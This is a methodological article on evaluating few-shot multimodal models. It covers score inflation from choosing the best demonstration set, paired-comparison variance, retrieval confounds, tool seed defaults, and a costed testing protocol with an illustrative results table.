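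Suppose two models are equally good and their scores have the same spread across sets of in-context examples. One laboratory reports its best result from ten random sets, and the other reports its result from a single random set. Ignoring noise from the questions, the first laboratory's model will score higher ten times out of eleven.

The higher score can be real, because some sets of examples do work better, and a company that will always use the winning set may keep much of the gain. But the score no longer measures how well the model performs with typical examples, and finding the best set required many labelled questions that don't appear in the prompt.

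### Hidden labels and true few-shot learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, object to calling it few-shot learning when the tester chooses the prompt with the help of a large labelled set. They call this "tuned few-shot learning", and use "true few-shot learning" for cases where the tester has only the few examples. A developer who compares ten sets of eight demonstrations on 500 labelled questions has used 580 labels, although the final prompt contains only eight.

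To find out how much the extra labels help, Perez and colleagues tested nine text models on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had up to 16 wordings, and the models received five examples. In the true few-shot condition, the researchers chose the wording by cross-validation. They showed the model four examples, measured how well it predicted the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been the one predicted. They averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples.

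The wordings chosen by cross-validation scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than the best wording, which the researchers identified using many labelled questions. Cross-validation closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, it found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. A second selection method, based on how well the model compresses the answers, did no better.

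The experiment varied the wording, not the examples, and used models from 2021 or earlier, so the 5–7 points may not apply to choosing demonstrations for a current multimodal model. The argument about hidden labels still applies. Perez and colleagues say a tuned few-shot result should be compared with ordinary training on the same total number of labelled examples. A tester who doesn't want to make that comparison can draw the example sets at random by a rule fixed in advance and report the average.

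### Comparing two models

If both models answer the same questions, a tester should calculate the difference on each question before averaging. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Sharing demonstration sets also helps, but only as far as the same sets are good for both models. For two models with similar accuracy and spread, the variance of the difference is roughly

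$$\frac{2\sigma_a^2(1-\rho_a)}{K} + \frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho_q)}{N}$$

where $\rho_q$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same questions, and $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the effects of the same sets on the two models. When the models don't share questions or sets, the corresponding correlation is zero.

For two models like the one in the earlier example, with correlations of 0.5 wherever they share something, the standard errors of the difference are:

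| Design | 1 set per model | 10 sets per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, different sets | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Same questions, different sets | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Same questions, same sets | 3.4 | 1.8 |

A 5-point lead could easily be noise with one shared set, but would be clear with ten. The correlation of 0.5 between set effects may be too optimistic. Lu and colleagues varied the order of the examples and found a correlation of only 0.05 between two sizes of GPT-3. At 0.05, the standard error with one shared set is 4.4 points, so sharing the set hardly helps. Testing more sets is the only way to find out whether the shared one favours one of the models.

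When a paper compares many models, some differences will look significant by chance. *VHELM* (2024) covers 22 multimodal models, which form 231 pairs. If all 22 were equally good, about 12 pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level. A tester can require stronger evidence for each pair, or name the important comparisons before running the test.

### Retrieved demonstrations

The formula for *K* fixed sets doesn't apply to retrieval, because each query gets its own examples. The effect of individual examples mostly averages out across queries, but all queries share the same retrieval method and pool, and a different pool might give a different score. To measure how much the score varies between pools, a tester can draw several at random from the available labelled data and repeat the whole test with each.

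A score obtained with retrieved examples measures the model, the retrieval method and the labelled pool together. It should therefore have its own column, with the pool size beside the number of shots.

Garosi (2026) tested multimodal models on ten image classification datasets and found that they were critically sensitive to the quality of their examples and did very badly with random ones. If one model is given retrieved examples and another is given random ones, much of the gap between their scores may come from the retrieval. Dogan and colleagues avoid this in *FewMMBench* by fixing the examples for each task and reporting results for random and retrieved examples separately.

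### What current tools do

Most multimodal testing tools make zero-shot testing easy and leave the few-shot tester with more work:

| Tool | Demonstrations | Relevant details |
|---|---|---|
| LMMs-Eval | None by default | Has a few-shot option with little testing behind it |
| VLMEvalKit | No few-shot setting described | Can run the circular test of answer options |
| VHELM | None | Uses at most 1,000 examples from each dataset |
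| lm-evaluation-harness (mainly for text) | None by default | Can draw examples at random, take the first *n*, or use a fixed list |
| EvalScope | Adjustable number | Doesn't choose examples at random unless told to |

VHELM's developers chose zero-shot prompts because ordinary users mostly write prompts without examples. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool with more than 330 benchmarks and 450 model configurations. The tool normally gives every model the same prompt for a benchmark, but developers can add a special prompt for their own model. Such a prompt may correct an unfair format or give the model an advantage, so testers should publish it with the score.

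LMMs-Eval's *Task Configuration* warns that its few-shot function is "not well tested so far". Default seeds can also mislead testers. A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random choices, and LMMs-Eval's *User Guide* lists fixed default values. lm-evaluation-harness also uses a fixed default seed, 1234, to choose examples, according to the source code of Oumi, an AI development platform. A fixed seed makes a result easier to reproduce. But if a tester runs the same command ten times without changing the seed, all ten runs use the same examples, so they don't show how much scores vary between sets of examples.

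The number of in-context examples can differ from what the tester intended. *Common Pitfalls* in lm-evaluation-harness warns that leaving the number unset may give different results from setting it to zero, because some task files have their own default. EvalScope's *VLMEvalKit Backend* warns that its two testing systems use different prompts, extraction rules and judges, and advises using only one within a comparison. It is therefore safest to record the full text of a few actual prompts, along with the tool's version and settings.

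Version 0.6 of LMMs-Eval added confidence intervals, clustered standard errors and paired comparisons. It also describes a stability test in which the model answers each question several times and the tester reports how often the answers agree. None of these measures the effect of choosing different demonstrations. A tester can adapt the stability test by changing the demonstration set between runs, but would also need to repeat one set unchanged to see how much variation comes from randomness in the model's answers alone.

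### A protocol and its costs

The following protocol is one reasonable way to combine these ideas. It assumes 1,000 questions and demonstrations about as long as the queries. Input is measured in query lengths, so a prompt with four demonstrations counts as five:

| Step | Runs per model | Input per model | Labelled examples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot baseline | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | What can the model do with an instruction alone? |
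| Ten fixed, balanced sets of four | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40 | How well does it do with examples, and how much does the choice matter? |
| Shot curve with 1, 2, 8 and 16 examples, using three sets and 250 questions | 3,000 | 23,250 | 36 more | Would a different number of examples change the result? |
| Mean, spread and standard error | 0 | 0 | 0 | How precise is the score? |
| Rankings with and without examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the conclusion depend on using examples? |

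The instruction should state the task and answer format and stay the same in every step. If the instruction changes, the tester can't tell whether a change in results comes from the examples or the wording. A separate set of zero-shot runs with different instructions would measure the effect of wording.

In a balanced set of examples for a test with four options, each letter is the right answer once. The tester should also vary which letter comes last, so that recency bias doesn't favour the same answer in every set. The tester should give all models the same ten sets and publish them. Wang and colleagues at Princeton used a similar design with ten balanced sets. Balanced sets suit a general comparison of models, but a hospital that plans to use examples with the natural mix of diagnoses should test with that mix.

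For the shot curve, the tester can extend three of the original sets to 8 and 16 examples and shorten them to 1 and 2. A single example can't be balanced, so the three one-example sets should at least have different answers. With three sets and 250 questions, the curve can show a change of about ten points but not a change of two. The tester should choose the number of examples for the main result in advance, because picking the highest point on the curve would inflate the score.

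The full protocol needs about 74 times as much input as the zero-shot test. The usual discount for repeated text can make this much cheaper, since each fixed set of examples appears at the start of 1,000 prompts. A tester who can't afford the full protocol can divide the questions among the ten sets. Including the zero-shot baseline, this takes 2,000 runs and about six times the zero-shot input, but it gives only a poor estimate of the spread.

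A report for two models could then look like this. The numbers are invented, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Result | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 58.0 (1.6) | 55.0 (1.6) | +3.0 (1.6) |
| Average accuracy over ten sets | 60.0 (1.8) | 65.0 (1.8) | −5.0 (1.8) |
| Standard deviation between sets | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sets in which the model leads | 1 | 9 | |

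The zero-shot lead is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. With examples, Model B is clearly ahead on average and leads in nine of the ten sets. The tester can recommend B for users who will supply similar examples, but shouldn't call it the better model in general. *SMMILE* reports a similar reversal between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its multiple-choice questions, which a table with only one setting would have hidden.
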